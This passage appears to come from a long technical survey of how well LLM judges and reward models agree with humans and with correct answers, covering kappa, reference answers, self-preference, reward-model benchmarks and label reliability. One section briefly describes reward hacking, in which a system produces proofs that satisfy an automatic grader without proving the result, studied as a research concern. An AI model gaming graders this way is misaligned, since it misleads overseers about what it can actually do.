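Norman and colleagues put more weight on the gap between raw agreement and kappa. On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33 to 41 points below its raw agreement, and they conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates judges' ability to tell answers apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51.

Correcting for chance accounts for less than half of Gemini's gap. If the two labels are equally common, raw agreement of 84.9% gives a kappa of 0.70, which is 15 points lower. This difference equals the judge's error rate, so it adds no information to the raw figure. It ranges from 15 to 21 points across the 21 judges.

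The rest probably comes from ties, which the study's raw figure excludes and its kappa seems to include. If people called 20% of pairs a tie and the judge never did, raw agreement of 84.9% on the other pairs would become 67.9% on all pairs. Chance agreement would be 40% and kappa about 0.47, well within the range the study reports.

In the 2023 figures, GPT-4 matched people on 85% of pairs when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. If chance agreement is one third, 66% gives a kappa of 0.49, very near the 0.48 that Norman and colleagues report. The low kappas therefore mostly reflect chance agreement and the judges' failure to call a tie when people do, neither of which the raw figure was meant to cover. Judges can fairly be criticised for missing ties, but that is a different error from picking the wrong winner.

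On JudgeBench, which has no tied labels, raw agreement and kappa are mostly consistent. Kimi K2.5's raw agreement of 86.4% implies a kappa of 0.73, and its reported kappa is 0.72. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. Its raw agreement of 96.4% implies a kappa of 0.93, but its reported kappa is 0.84, below Claude Opus 4.6's 0.88. One possible explanation is that the raw figure excludes about 5% of Gemini's verdicts because they were ties or unreadable. If such verdicts counted as misses, Gemini would score about 92% and Claude about 94%, which would reverse their order but leave both far ahead of GPT-4o.

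### Judging what you can't solve

An LLM judge that can't solve a problem can favor the wrong answer rather than just be unsure. If it makes the same mistake as the answer it is grading, it will approve that answer because the result matches its own, and it will mark the correct answer wrong.

Tan and colleagues tested whether judging is easier than solving by having four models answer the JudgeBench questions. Overall, the models were about as accurate at one as at the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 65% of the questions and judged 64% of the pairs correctly. GPT-4o solved 55% and judged 57% correctly, but its solving rate was bound to fall somewhere in the middle because the set contains only questions it gets right some of the time.

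Maths was easier to judge than to solve. GPT-4o solved 59% of the maths questions but picked the right answer in 75% of the maths pairs, perhaps because a faulty step is easier to spot than to avoid. Coding was harder to judge than to solve for all four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly. Each of these figures could be off by ten points or more because the maths and coding sets are small. The judges also lost marks when they reversed their verdicts.

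*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge fails on the same questions that it can't answer, which averages for whole models can't show. The researchers collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions, 40 from the maths and reasoning parts of MT-Bench and 160 new ones on business and finance. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each answer as correct or incorrect, with a human-written solution to refer to, and the researchers dropped the 13% of cases on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

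The table shows how well four judges agreed with the analysts when grading one answer at a time. The scores are too low to be raw agreement and look like a chance-corrected coefficient such as kappa.

| Judge | Questions it solved, no reference | Questions it failed, no reference | Questions it failed, own answer as reference | Questions it failed, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
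| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Three of the four judges were much worse at grading answers to questions they had answered incorrectly themselves than to questions they had answered correctly. Yi 1.5 34B graded both poorly. When given a human-written solution, the judges graded the same answers fairly well (last column), which suggests that the questions they had failed were not simply ambiguous or hard for anyone to grade.

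### What a reference answer changes

A judge needs much less ability to compare an answer with a reference than to solve the problem itself. Krumdick and colleagues report that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed better with the analysts when it had good human references than GPT-4o did with references written by a model.

Reference answers written by models can be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 maths and reasoning references that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. In a question about the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got 0 instead of 3, and concluded that there is no triangle. A judge that relies on this reference will penalise every correct answer.

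The human references may look somewhat better than they are because the analysts worked from the same solutions, so part of the improvement comes from two readers using the same answer key. This is not a serious problem for questions with a single right answer, because the grader should follow the key.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 LLM judges. Judges and people both saw the correct answer and scored 1,994 responses to factual and technical questions as right, partly right or wrong. Pairs of people agreed with an average kappa of 0.80, and half of the judges agreed with people at about that level or slightly above it.

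Newer models had no clear advantage. Judges' scores correlated with the average human score at 0.88 for Llama 3 70B, 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.81 for a chat version of GPT-5. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from April 2024, had the highest kappa, 0.81. In tests by Norman and colleagues, where judges had no reference answer, the same model had the lowest kappa of the 21 judges on JudgeBench. The two studies use different questions, but the contrast is sharp enough to suggest that LLMs differ as judges of correctness mainly in whether they can find the answer themselves.

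Reference answers help judges on some tasks but not all. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy on 500 test pairs was 0.65 without help, 0.85 with background knowledge and 0.92 with a reference answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's success rates on right and wrong answers. Some of the gain from the reference is mechanical, because a correct answer often repeats it almost word for word. With summaries, where many versions are acceptable, a reference seemed to make the judge mark more correct sentences as wrong, though the increase was significant under only one of two scoring methods.

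When the answer is a number or a name, developers may not need a judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that a program comparing the output with the answer key was the most precise check it measured. A judge is useful when a program would mark answers incorrectly because of their wording. In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026), fixed rules and a judge marked the same 10,890 short answers, giving overall accuracies of 46.8% and 47.3% respectively. The two methods could still have disagreed on individual answers, since disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

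LLM judges tend to score responses generously when they have no reference to compare them with. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate single responses and found that scores bunched near the top of the scale and changed from run to run.

### Grading written proofs

A grader must follow a proof's argument because there is no final number to check, and there may be several valid routes to the same result.

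*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on 840 proofs from 14 models. The problems were in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The models' average grades from the automatic grader and from the experts had a correlation of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. For a group of 170 unreleased models, the correlation was 0.87.

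These figures describe averages, which can agree even if many individual grades are wrong. If a grader passes or fails each proof and gets one in five wrong at random, a model that truly solves 20% of the problems will score about 32%, and one that solves 60% will score about 56%. The average grade rises linearly with the true solve rate, so with enough proofs the correlation between them across models will be close to 1. The study therefore recommends using the grader in addition to human checking when individual grades matter.

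The risk grows when a system can adapt to its grader. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) graded most of its results on these problems automatically, but competition medallists and mathematicians also marked one full run for each of two models. The paper treats any gap between the automatic and human marks as a possible sign of reward hacking, in which a system produces text that satisfies the grader without proving the result.

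Human experts also disagree with each other. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which uses research-level problems, several mathematicians independently graded answers to 43 questions. They agreed 94% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 67% on whether the answer contained faulty logic and 69% on how much insight it showed. Some graders marked an answer down because they didn't know that a theorem it cited existed. The benchmark's usual graders were specialists in their own questions and would probably have agreed more often. Still, a model that agreed with one expert on 70% of verdicts about faulty logic might be doing as well as a second expert.

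### Do judges favour their own answers?

Developers often use a model to judge its own answers, or those of a related model, against a competitor's. Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own answers by comparing each judge's verdicts with human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. However, both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so the researchers reached no conclusion.

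On reasoning tasks, much of what looks like a judge favouring its own answers can be explained more simply by its inability to solve the problem. If a model wrongly calculates that a triangle has an area of 0, it will prefer its own 0 to a rival's 3 when it acts as the judge. It would prefer a 0 from any other model just as much.

A researcher could separate the two causes by comparing how often a judge picks its own wrong answers with how often it picks the same wrong answers from another model. If the rates were 70% and 65%, self-preference would explain at most 5 percentage points, and some of that difference might come from a familiar style of explanation.

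The effect to rule out is considerable. Tan and colleagues built a second set of answer pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. Claude judged 64% of the GPT-4o pairs correctly but only 45% of its own, while GPT-4o scored 57% on its own pairs and 54% on Claude's. Claude was about 8 points ahead of GPT-4o on GPT-4o's answers and 9 points behind on its own. Self-preference can't explain this, because both answers in each pair came from the same model. Each judge was relatively weak on the questions it had trouble solving itself.

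Judges with a reference show little sign of favouring themselves, as we would expect if self-preference came mainly from not knowing the answer. Krumdick and colleagues found that human references reduced self-preference. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference, and its judges could accurately grade questions they had answered wrongly themselves. In the retail study, two other models regraded all 16,800 answers that a Qwen model had judged. Compared with them, the Qwen judge showed no significant bias towards the Qwen family.

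These results don't prove that judges favor their own answers only because they can't identify the correct one, since a clear reference answer also limits how much a biased judge can favor its own. The harder cases are essays, advice and explanations that are equally correct. These have no answer key, and a judge may favor its own style for the same reasons it writes that way.

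## What do reward models agree with?

A reward model agrees with the people or models that labelled its training pairs, to the extent that the training worked. Its agreement with the correct answer also depends on how carefully those pairs were labelled and which language model the developers started from. By mid-2025, the best reward models scored above 80% on tests with checked answers. A reward model from 2024 scored most of the wrong solutions to a set of grade-school maths problems higher than the reference solution.

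### From choices to scores

Most reward models that output only a score use the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. For answers A and B with scores a and b, it gives the probability that a person prefers A as 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Arena uses the same formula to rank language models, with a coefficient for each language model in place of each answer's score.

Suppose plan A scores 1.7 and plan B scores 0.9. The difference of 0.8 means the model gives A a 69% chance of being preferred. The training penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the plan a person actually chose. It is 0.37 if the person chose A and 1.17 if they chose B. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty, which raises the scores of chosen plans and lowers those of rejected ones. Unexpected choices have a stronger effect. Here, choosing B has a little over twice the effect on the scores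 that choosing A has.

If seven people out of ten choose A, the penalty is lowest when the gap is ln(7/3), or 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 70%. The gap therefore reflects how lopsided the votes were. Right maths answers got 74% of Arena votes against wrong ones, which corresponds to a gap of 1.05. If 90% of voters favoured the neater of two correct answers, the gap would be 2.20. If the two effects simply add up, a neat wrong answer would then outscore a plain right one by 1.15, and the model would give it a 76% chance of winning.

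This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both doesn't change the result, so a score of 1.7 has no meaning by itself, and comparing scores across questions can be misleading.

The size of a gap also depends on how developers collect the pairs. They often have a language model write N answers, then mark the best as chosen and one of the others as rejected. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses a simplified version, in which the rejected answer is a separate random draw. The gap between two answers then grows roughly as N × ln(F₁/F₂), where F is the share of the language model's answers that are no better than the one in question. For answers at the 90th and 45th percentiles, this term is 2.8 when N is 4 and 11.1 when N is 16, even though the answers' quality and order are the same.

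A score-only model can't write out a calculation to check it before it outputs a number. Generative reward models, such as the one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, write out an assessment first. This makes them slower, but it should help most when the label depends on working through the problem.

### Where the tests get their labels

Researchers test a reward model by checking how often it gives the better answer the higher score. The tests differ in who decided which answer was better.

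| Test | Answers compared | Source of the label | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Two | Reused from earlier evaluations in chat, safety and reasoning | 50% |
| RewardBench 2, maths | One right, three wrong | Most common answer among several models, then a check by hand | 25% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | One accurate, three inaccurate | Agreement between two LLM judges | 25% |
| RM-Bench | One right, one wrong, in varying styles | Correctness of the content | 50% |
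| PPE, human preference | Two | Arena votes | 50% |
| PPE, correctness | Right and wrong answers | Answer keys and automatic checks from five benchmarks | 50% for a pair |

RewardBench was the first of these and became the most widely used. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed its successor, *RewardBench 2*, to be harder, and took most of the questions from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. For the 183 maths questions, they sampled five answers from each of several models and treated the most common result as correct. A small language model sorted the answers into right and wrong, and the researchers then checked every example themselves. One question is what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The right answer is acute scalene, but the wrong answers classify it as obtuse, two of them on the false grounds that 80° is more than 90°.

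The factuality labels are weaker because they rest on agreement between two LLM judges. Some of the answers came from models told to insert subtle errors. GPT-4o labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each group of four. Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of groups on which the two judges disagreed, and spot-checked the rest. If both judges made the same mistake, a reward model that also made it would be scored as correct.

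Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of preference pairs and found that the Tulu collection gave better results on factuality than the Skywork collection. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model trained on Tulu scored 75.4% and the one trained on Skywork scored 62.5%. But GPT-4o also labelled the Tulu pairs, so some of the 13-point difference may come from the model learning GPT-4o's habits instead of learning to recognise errors.

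Scores on these two subsets also look low next to the others because the right answer has to beat three wrong ones. A model that scores 77.6% fails on 22.4% of questions, but on each of those it may have ranked one, two or all three wrong answers above the right one. Its accuracy on single pairs could be anywhere from 78% to 93%.

RM-Bench varies the style of the right and wrong answers. In its hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a 2024 reward model, got 89% of the easy pairs right but 42% of the hard ones, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

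### The best scores in mid-2025

The highest scores for score-only models come from Skywork AI researchers reporting on their own models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a standard release with 8 billion parameters and an experimental version with more training data. The last column gives the best judge or generative reward model from the main comparison in either that paper or Malik and colleagues' paper.

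| Test | Skywork V2, 8B | Experimental version | Best judge or generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 96.4% | 97.8% | 93.9% (EvalPlanner, 70B) |
| RewardBench 2, maths | 77.6% | 83.1% | 89.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 84.6% | 87.9% | 87.2% (LMUnit, 72B) |
| RM-Bench, all pairs | 92.8% | 96.0% | 83.9% (RM-R1, 32B) |
| PPE, human preference | 77.3% | 79.8% | 67.7% (GPT-4o) |
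| PPE, correctness | 83.4% | 87.2% | 73.7% (J1, 70B, 32 runs combined) |

Malik and colleagues list the same RewardBench 2 scores for the standard release. The last column is probably the most out of date, because the 2026 judges that Norman and colleagues tested are much better than GPT-4o at picking correct answers.

The Skywork scores depend heavily on the starting model. When Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the same pairs but started from Qwen3 8B instead of Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 7 to 8 points lower than the Llama version, with 70.6% on PPE's Arena votes and 75.1% on PPE's checked answers.

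Writing out an assessment seems to help more with judging correctness than with predicting votes. J1, a generative model with 70 billion parameters, beat INF-ORM, a score-only model of the same size, by about 2 points on the Arena votes (66.3% against 64.2%) and by more than 8 on the checked answers (72.9% against 64.4%). The two models had different training data, so the format may not explain the whole difference. At a smaller size, J1 had no advantage: its 8B version scored 60.3% on the votes and 59.2% on the checked answers, while the score-only ArmoRM scored 60.6% on both.

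Liu and colleagues also tested how much careful labelling matters. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across the tests and added new pairs whose labels people had reviewed in one of three ways. The average rose by 0.4 points when reviewers saw only the conversation and the two answers, much as Arena voters do, and by 1.1 points when they also had notes on the task and on what a good answer needed. It rose by 3.2 points under the full procedure, in which reviewers could also use search engines and language models, and had to search when checking facts and have code run before judging it. The best reward models therefore learned from more than raw preferences, because some of the people who reviewed their labels had checked the answers.

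### Wrong maths solutions with high scores

Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) needed a reward model for maths, so they tested several that ranked near the top of RewardBench (*Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*). A language model solved the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set, and each reward model scored the language model's solution and the reference solution. They counted an error when a wrong solution scored higher than the reference. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B made this error on just over 12% of problems.

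That figure is a share of all problems, including those the language model solved correctly, where this kind of error is impossible. The table below shows the recalculated results for solutions by Llama 3.1 8B.

| Reward model | Errors, share of all problems | Wrong solutions scored above the reference | Right solutions scored above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 12.2% | 67% | 97% |
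| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 5.2% | 32% | 49% |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% | 20% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 3.3% | 20% | 63% |

The first model scored the wrong solution above GSM8K's reference solution two times out of three. But it also scored nearly every right solution above the reference, which suggests that it mostly rewarded the way language models write. The reference solutions are terse, and a step-by-step explanation may have scored higher whatever answer it reached. Nemotron's scores depended much more on whether the solution was right.

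Dividing by all problems can also make a reward model look better or worse depending on how many mistakes the solutions contain. URM's error rate was 7.2% with solutions by Mistral 7B and 3.4% with solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but Mistral made far more mistakes. URM scored 13% of Mistral's mistakes above the reference, compared with 20% of Llama's.

The same caution applies to Nemotron's 136 errors on 4,919 problems from MetaMathQA, a collection derived from GSM8K and a set of harder competition problems. That is an error rate of 2.8% across all problems, but if the language model got a quarter of them wrong, Nemotron would have misjudged about 11% of the wrong solutions. Dokmeci and colleagues later limited the effect of such errors by using a separate check to sort solutions into right and wrong. Nemotron only chose the highest-scoring solution within each group, so it could not turn a wrong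 solution into a preferred one.

Newer reward models still make these errors. Pukdee and colleagues scored several solutions to each GSM8K problem, apparently with Skywork-Reward-V2, and found that the scores of correct and incorrect solutions "overlap substantially". They report that a "non-trivial fraction" of correct solutions scored below incorrect solutions to the same problem, but don't give the figure.

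The overlap by itself is weak evidence of errors, because scores can overlap even when the model orders every pair correctly. For example, it could score the right and wrong solutions 25 and 20 on one problem, and 15 and 10 on another. When Pukdee and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the right solution scored at least 2 points higher, the scores of right and wrong solutions still overlapped heavily.

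They also made the test harder by pairing a random right solution with the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose a reward model scores any given wrong solution above the right one 5% of the time. With eight wrong solutions and independent errors, at least one will score higher than the right one about 34% of the time. Training a language model to maximise the score selects high-scoring answers in much the same way, so a small error rate on random pairs can become a large one during training.

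### How votes and correctness can rank models alike

Malik and colleagues ran 17 reward models on both parts of PPE, one testing agreement with human votes and the other testing correctness. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.93, which is surprising given how often votes and correctness differ.

A correlation across models doesn't measure agreement between labels. Suppose that votes and correctness labels favour the same answer on 60 of 100 pairs and different answers on the other 40. Three invented reward models produce these results:

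| Reward model | Right on the 60 agreed pairs | Matches votes on the 40 disputed pairs | Matches correctness on the 40 disputed pairs | Total, votes | Total, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 36 | 22 | 18 | 58 | 54 |
| Medium | 45 | 21 | 19 | 66 | 64 |
| Strong | 54 | 24 | 16 | 78 | 70 |

Both tests rank the three models in the same order, with a correlation of 0.97, although their labels disagree on 40% of pairs. A better model gets more of the agreed pairs right, which raises its score on both tests. The disputed pairs barely affect the ranking because each model matches a given test's labels on a similar share of them.

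The two kinds of label are even less directly linked in PPE, because its votes and its checked answers cover different questions. The correlation therefore can't show whether voters would have chosen the correct answers.

The 0.93 also depends on which models Malik and colleagues included. They deliberately made three of the 17 bad by training them on pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The worst matched 36% of the votes and 40% of the correctness labels. A model trained to choose the worse answer will score poorly on almost any test, and such extreme scores pull the correlation towards 1. Without the three, the correlation is about 0.63, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.15 to 0.87.

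The correlation between agreement with voters and accuracy on checked answers can be lower still among models of similar quality. In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, eight older open reward models scored between 59% and 64% on the votes and between 61% and 64% on the checked answers, and the correlation between the two scores was only about 0.15. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but a developer choosing among them by their agreement with voters would have learned very little about which best recognised correct answers.

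### Do the tests predict results in use?

Developers use these tests so they don't have to try out every reward model. Malik and colleagues checked whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results in two uses. In the first, best-of-16 sampling, a language model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. The second is training a language model on the reward model's scores with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

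RewardBench 2 scores predicted well how good reward models were at picking the best of 16 answers. Across 113 reward models, the average score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers on seven benchmarks. The maths subset predicted results in maths and programming especially well. The researchers generated the answers with a fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B before its preference training, because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice hardly mattered.

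The test was much less useful for training. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with each of the 17 reward models. Before training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The table gives the average for each group of reward models.

| Group of reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | PPE, votes | PPE, correctness | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
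| Built from Tulu, with matching training questions | 9 | 60.6 | 62.1 | 60.1 | 51.9 | 60.1 |
| Built from Tulu, with other training questions | 2 | 66.5 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 | 57.8 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 71.4 | 63.4 | 64.2 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Deliberately bad | 3 | 23.2 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 36.8 | 49.5 |

The tests identified the bad reward models, but among the other 14, a higher score on RewardBench 2 went with a worse result after PPO (a correlation of about −0.72). The Llama-based models had the highest average scores on RewardBench 2 and both parts of PPE and picked the best answers out of 16, but they barely improved the Tulu model. RM-Bench and the original RewardBench would have misled a developer in the same way.

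The negative correlation comes largely from differences between the groups. In the first group, RewardBench 2 scores ranged from about 50 to 69, but the results after PPO all fell between 59.5 and 60.7. Once a reward model was reasonably good and matched the model being trained, a better score made almost no difference to the PPO results.

Malik and colleagues trained two reward models on the same Tulu preference pairs with the same settings, starting one from Tulu and the other from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The Llama version scored higher on RewardBench 2 (69.4 against 60.0), but the language model trained against it with PPO scored lower (56.4 against 59.5). The researchers advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of using the finished reward model. This evidence comes from one small language model, and it doesn't explain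 why a mismatch between the reward model's starting model and the language model does so much harm.

### Why reward models agree with each other

When Liu and colleagues examined RewardBench, 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

Reward models keep the abilities and gaps of the model they are built from. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, reward models built from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct reached 71.6% on the maths subset, more than those built from Llama and Tulu models ten times the size. Qwen is itself strong at maths. If a starting model can't tell that a solution is wrong, the reward models built from it may all miss the same error.

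Reward models also inherit a preference for certain writing from the models they are built on. Malik and colleagues had their reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 questions. Reward models built from Tulu, Llama or Qwen each ranked answers from their own family slightly higher than the other reward models did. This held whichever preference data the researchers used for training.

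The six reward models in the plan study by Balepur and colleagues agreed with each other far more often than their accuracy can explain. Two models that each matched measured helpfulness 60% of the time, as the best of the six did on maths, would agree on 52% of questions if nothing else linked them. But any two of the six agreed on at least 73%, so something other than measured helpfulness was making their scores similar.

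Averaging several reward models cancels only the errors they don't share. If their errors have equal variance and each pair has a correlation of ρ, an average of n models is as accurate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

models with independent errors. For six models and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.7 models. With the same correlation, a hundred models would still be worth slightly less than two. A developer would gain more from one reward model with a different starting point and different labels, or from checking the final answer when there is a known solution.

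Averaging raw scores also works poorly, because a model whose training produced wide gaps between scores will outweigh the others. Malik and colleagues avoided this in their study of writing tastes by converting each model's scores to ranks. This puts the models on the same scale but doesn't remove errors that all of them make.

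## What does agreement near 50% mean?

Two signals that agree on about half of all pairs may track different things, or they may track the same thing but be measured too noisily to show it. The study may have had too few pairs, or counted many ties as half a match. The answers in each pair may have been about equally good, or unusually hard to tell apart. One of the labels may be unreliable, or groups of raters with opposite tastes may have cancelled each other out. There is a test for each of these six explanations, and the claim that the signals track different things is convincing only once all six have been ruled out.

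### Too few pairs, or too many ties

Balepur and colleagues compared nine proxies with measured helpfulness on 150 maths and 150 trivia questions. With 150 pairs, the 95% interval around 50% extends about 8 percentage points either way. The table gives their four highest agreement figures and the pooled figure for users' votes. The p-value is the probability that coin flips would produce agreement at least as far from 50%, in either direction.

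| Signal compared with measured helpfulness | Agreement | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent success, trivia | 62.7% | 0.002 |
| Nemotron, maths | 60.0% | 0.02 |
| LLM judge, maths | 58.7% | 0.04 |
| Agent success, maths (InternLM2 ties with it) | 57.3% | 0.09 |
| User preference, both topics | 53.8% | 0.19 |

Nine proxies on two topics make 18 comparisons. If all nine chose at random, about one of the 18 would still be expected to have a p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, so each comparison needs a p-value below 0.0028. Only agent success on trivia passes, with 94 matches out of 150, the minimum needed.

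All 18 figures are above 50%, and they average 55%. This hints at a weak link between the proxies and helpfulness, since 18 independent figures would almost never come out this way by chance. But the figures are not independent, because all the proxies on a topic are compared with the same 150 helpfulness labels and the six reward models mostly agree with each other. Chance agreement with the labels would therefore raise many of the figures together.

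Users' votes can't be distinguished from chance, since the 95% interval runs from 48% to 59%. If the true rate is 53.8%, a study would need about 1,300 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50%.

Counting ties as half a match pulls the agreement figure towards 50%. If a share t of the pairs are ties, the distance from 50% is multiplied by 1 − t. A judge that matches users on 80% of the decided pairs but calls a tie on 60% of all pairs would score 62%. Recomputing agreement without the ties shows how large this effect is. For users' votes, the figure rises from 53.8% to 54.1%, so ties explain almost none of its closeness to 50%.

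### What an unreliable label does to agreement

Suppose that one plan in every pair really is better. A proxy picks it with probability p, and the label used to test the proxy picks it with probability q. If their mistakes are independent, the two agree when both are right, which has probability pq, or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The sum of these simplifies to

agreement = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½).

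If a proxy is right 80% of the time and the label is right 70% of the time, they therefore agree on ½ + 2 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, of pairs. Even a perfect proxy would agree with the label on only 70%. Someone who treated the label as the truth would conclude that the proxy is wrong on 38% of pairs, when it is wrong on 20%.

Solving for p gives the proxy's accuracy from the observed agreement:

p = ½ + (agreement − ½) / (2q − 1).

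The next table applies this to two of the figures from the plan study, for several assumed values of q.

| Label is right | Implied accuracy of users' votes (53.8% observed) | Implied accuracy of agent success on trivia (62.7% observed) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54% | 63% |
| 90% | 55% | 66% |
| 80% | 56% | 71% |
| 70% | 60% | 82% |
| 60% | 69% | Over 100% |

The last cell can't be a true rate, because a proxy with independent errors can't match a label more often than the label is right. In that case, the 62.7% agreement would have to be partly luck.

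The correction also widens the margin of error. If the label is right 70% of the time, correcting the users' 53.8% gives 60%, but the margin grows from 5 or 6 points either side to about 14. Knowing that a label is unreliable explains why agreement is low, but it doesn't recover the missing information.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives a more general version for judges that mark single answers as right or wrong. It allows the human annotator's error rate to differ between correct and incorrect answers. Without a correction, the judge's measured error rates describe its agreement with the annotator, which may differ from its accuracy. The correction is impossible if the annotator approves wrong answers at the same rate as right ones, just as the formula above divides by zero when q is ½.

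Researchers have long made the same adjustment to correlations. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) tested a model that predicts how safe a street looks. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.262 with the average human rating, but noise in the ratings limited even a perfect model to an expected correlation of 0.737. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a corrected correlation of 0.355. Noise therefore explains part of the low correlation, but the model is still a weak predictor after the correction.

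### When the mistakes are not independent

The formula fails if the proxy and the label tend to be wrong on the same pairs, or if they tend to be wrong on different pairs. When the proxy is right on 80 of 100 pairs and the label is right on 70, they agree on 90 pairs if the proxy's 20 mistakes are all among the label's 30. They agree on only 50 if none of them are. Two signals can therefore each be well above chance and still agree only 50% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing.

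People and language models can make the same mistakes, such as favouring an answer that repeats words from the question. High agreement between them may then come partly from these shared mistakes, and the formula would overestimate their accuracy. Checking a sample of pairs against a source that neither has influenced, such as an answer key, shows how often both are wrong.

### How often would a label come out the same?

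To use the formula, researchers need an estimate of q. They can get one by collecting the label twice from separate groups of people. If each version is independently right with probability q, the two match with probability

r = ½ + 2(q − ½)².

This is the label's reliability, r. If a label is right with probability q = 70%, labelling the same pair again gives the same result only 58% of the time. If q is 90%, the result is the same 82% of the time. When some pairs are much easier to label than others, estimating the average q from r gives a slightly high figure.

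In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the annotator whose labels served as the reference classified 232 camera frames in May and again in August, and changed 54% of the exact labels. But among the 161 frames that got a visibility class both times, 89% stayed on the same side of a good-or-poor division. A study that scored a model on the exact labels would have counted much of the annotator's inconsistency as model error.

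A label can also be repeatable and wrong. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave very steady verdicts, but each favoured one answer position, whose share of wins was 19 points from an even split for Qwen and nearly 13 points for Gemini. Relabelling reveals only mistakes that vary from one collection to the next, so it is best done with different people and with the answers in a different order.

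### How reliable is measured helpfulness?

Balepur and colleagues didn't collect a second set of results, but we can use the number of users to estimate roughly how reliably the first set identifies the better plan. Each plan was used about eight or nine times. Suppose 75% of people would succeed with one plan and 65% with the other, and eight people try each. The better plan would come out ahead about 67% of the time, counting a tie as half. Raising that to 90% would take nearly 70 people per plan.

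The real label is probably more reliable than this example suggests, because it also uses solving times and corrects for users' skill. It is much more reliable for pairs with a large difference, such as the basketball problem, where eight new users per plan would almost certainly give the same winner.

The five runs of the fitting procedure matched, but they all used the same users' results, so they don't show whether new users would give the same label. To test that, someone could split the existing users into two random halves, fit the model to each, and count how often the halves agree. Each half would have only about four uses per plan, so the result would understate the reliability of the full data.

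Users' votes have a similar problem. If 60% of all users would prefer one plan, a majority of nine voters would favour it 73% of the time. Suppose every pair were this close on both measures, and most users always preferred the more helpful plan. The votes would be right 73% of the time and the helpfulness label 67%, so the formula gives agreement of 58%. This is within the interval of 48% to 59% around the observed figure, so the data would be compatible with most users preferring the more helpful plan in every pair.

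That case is extreme, since some of the plan pairs clearly weren't close. The votes also contain a real pattern, because they matched the LLM judge's verdicts on 68% of questions, while random votes would have matched them only about half the time. Measured helpfulness agreed most often with agent success, but only 62.7% of the time, so an outsider can't tell whether it is a good measure of something the other signals miss or a noisy measure of something they partly capture.

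### Equally good answers and hard pairs

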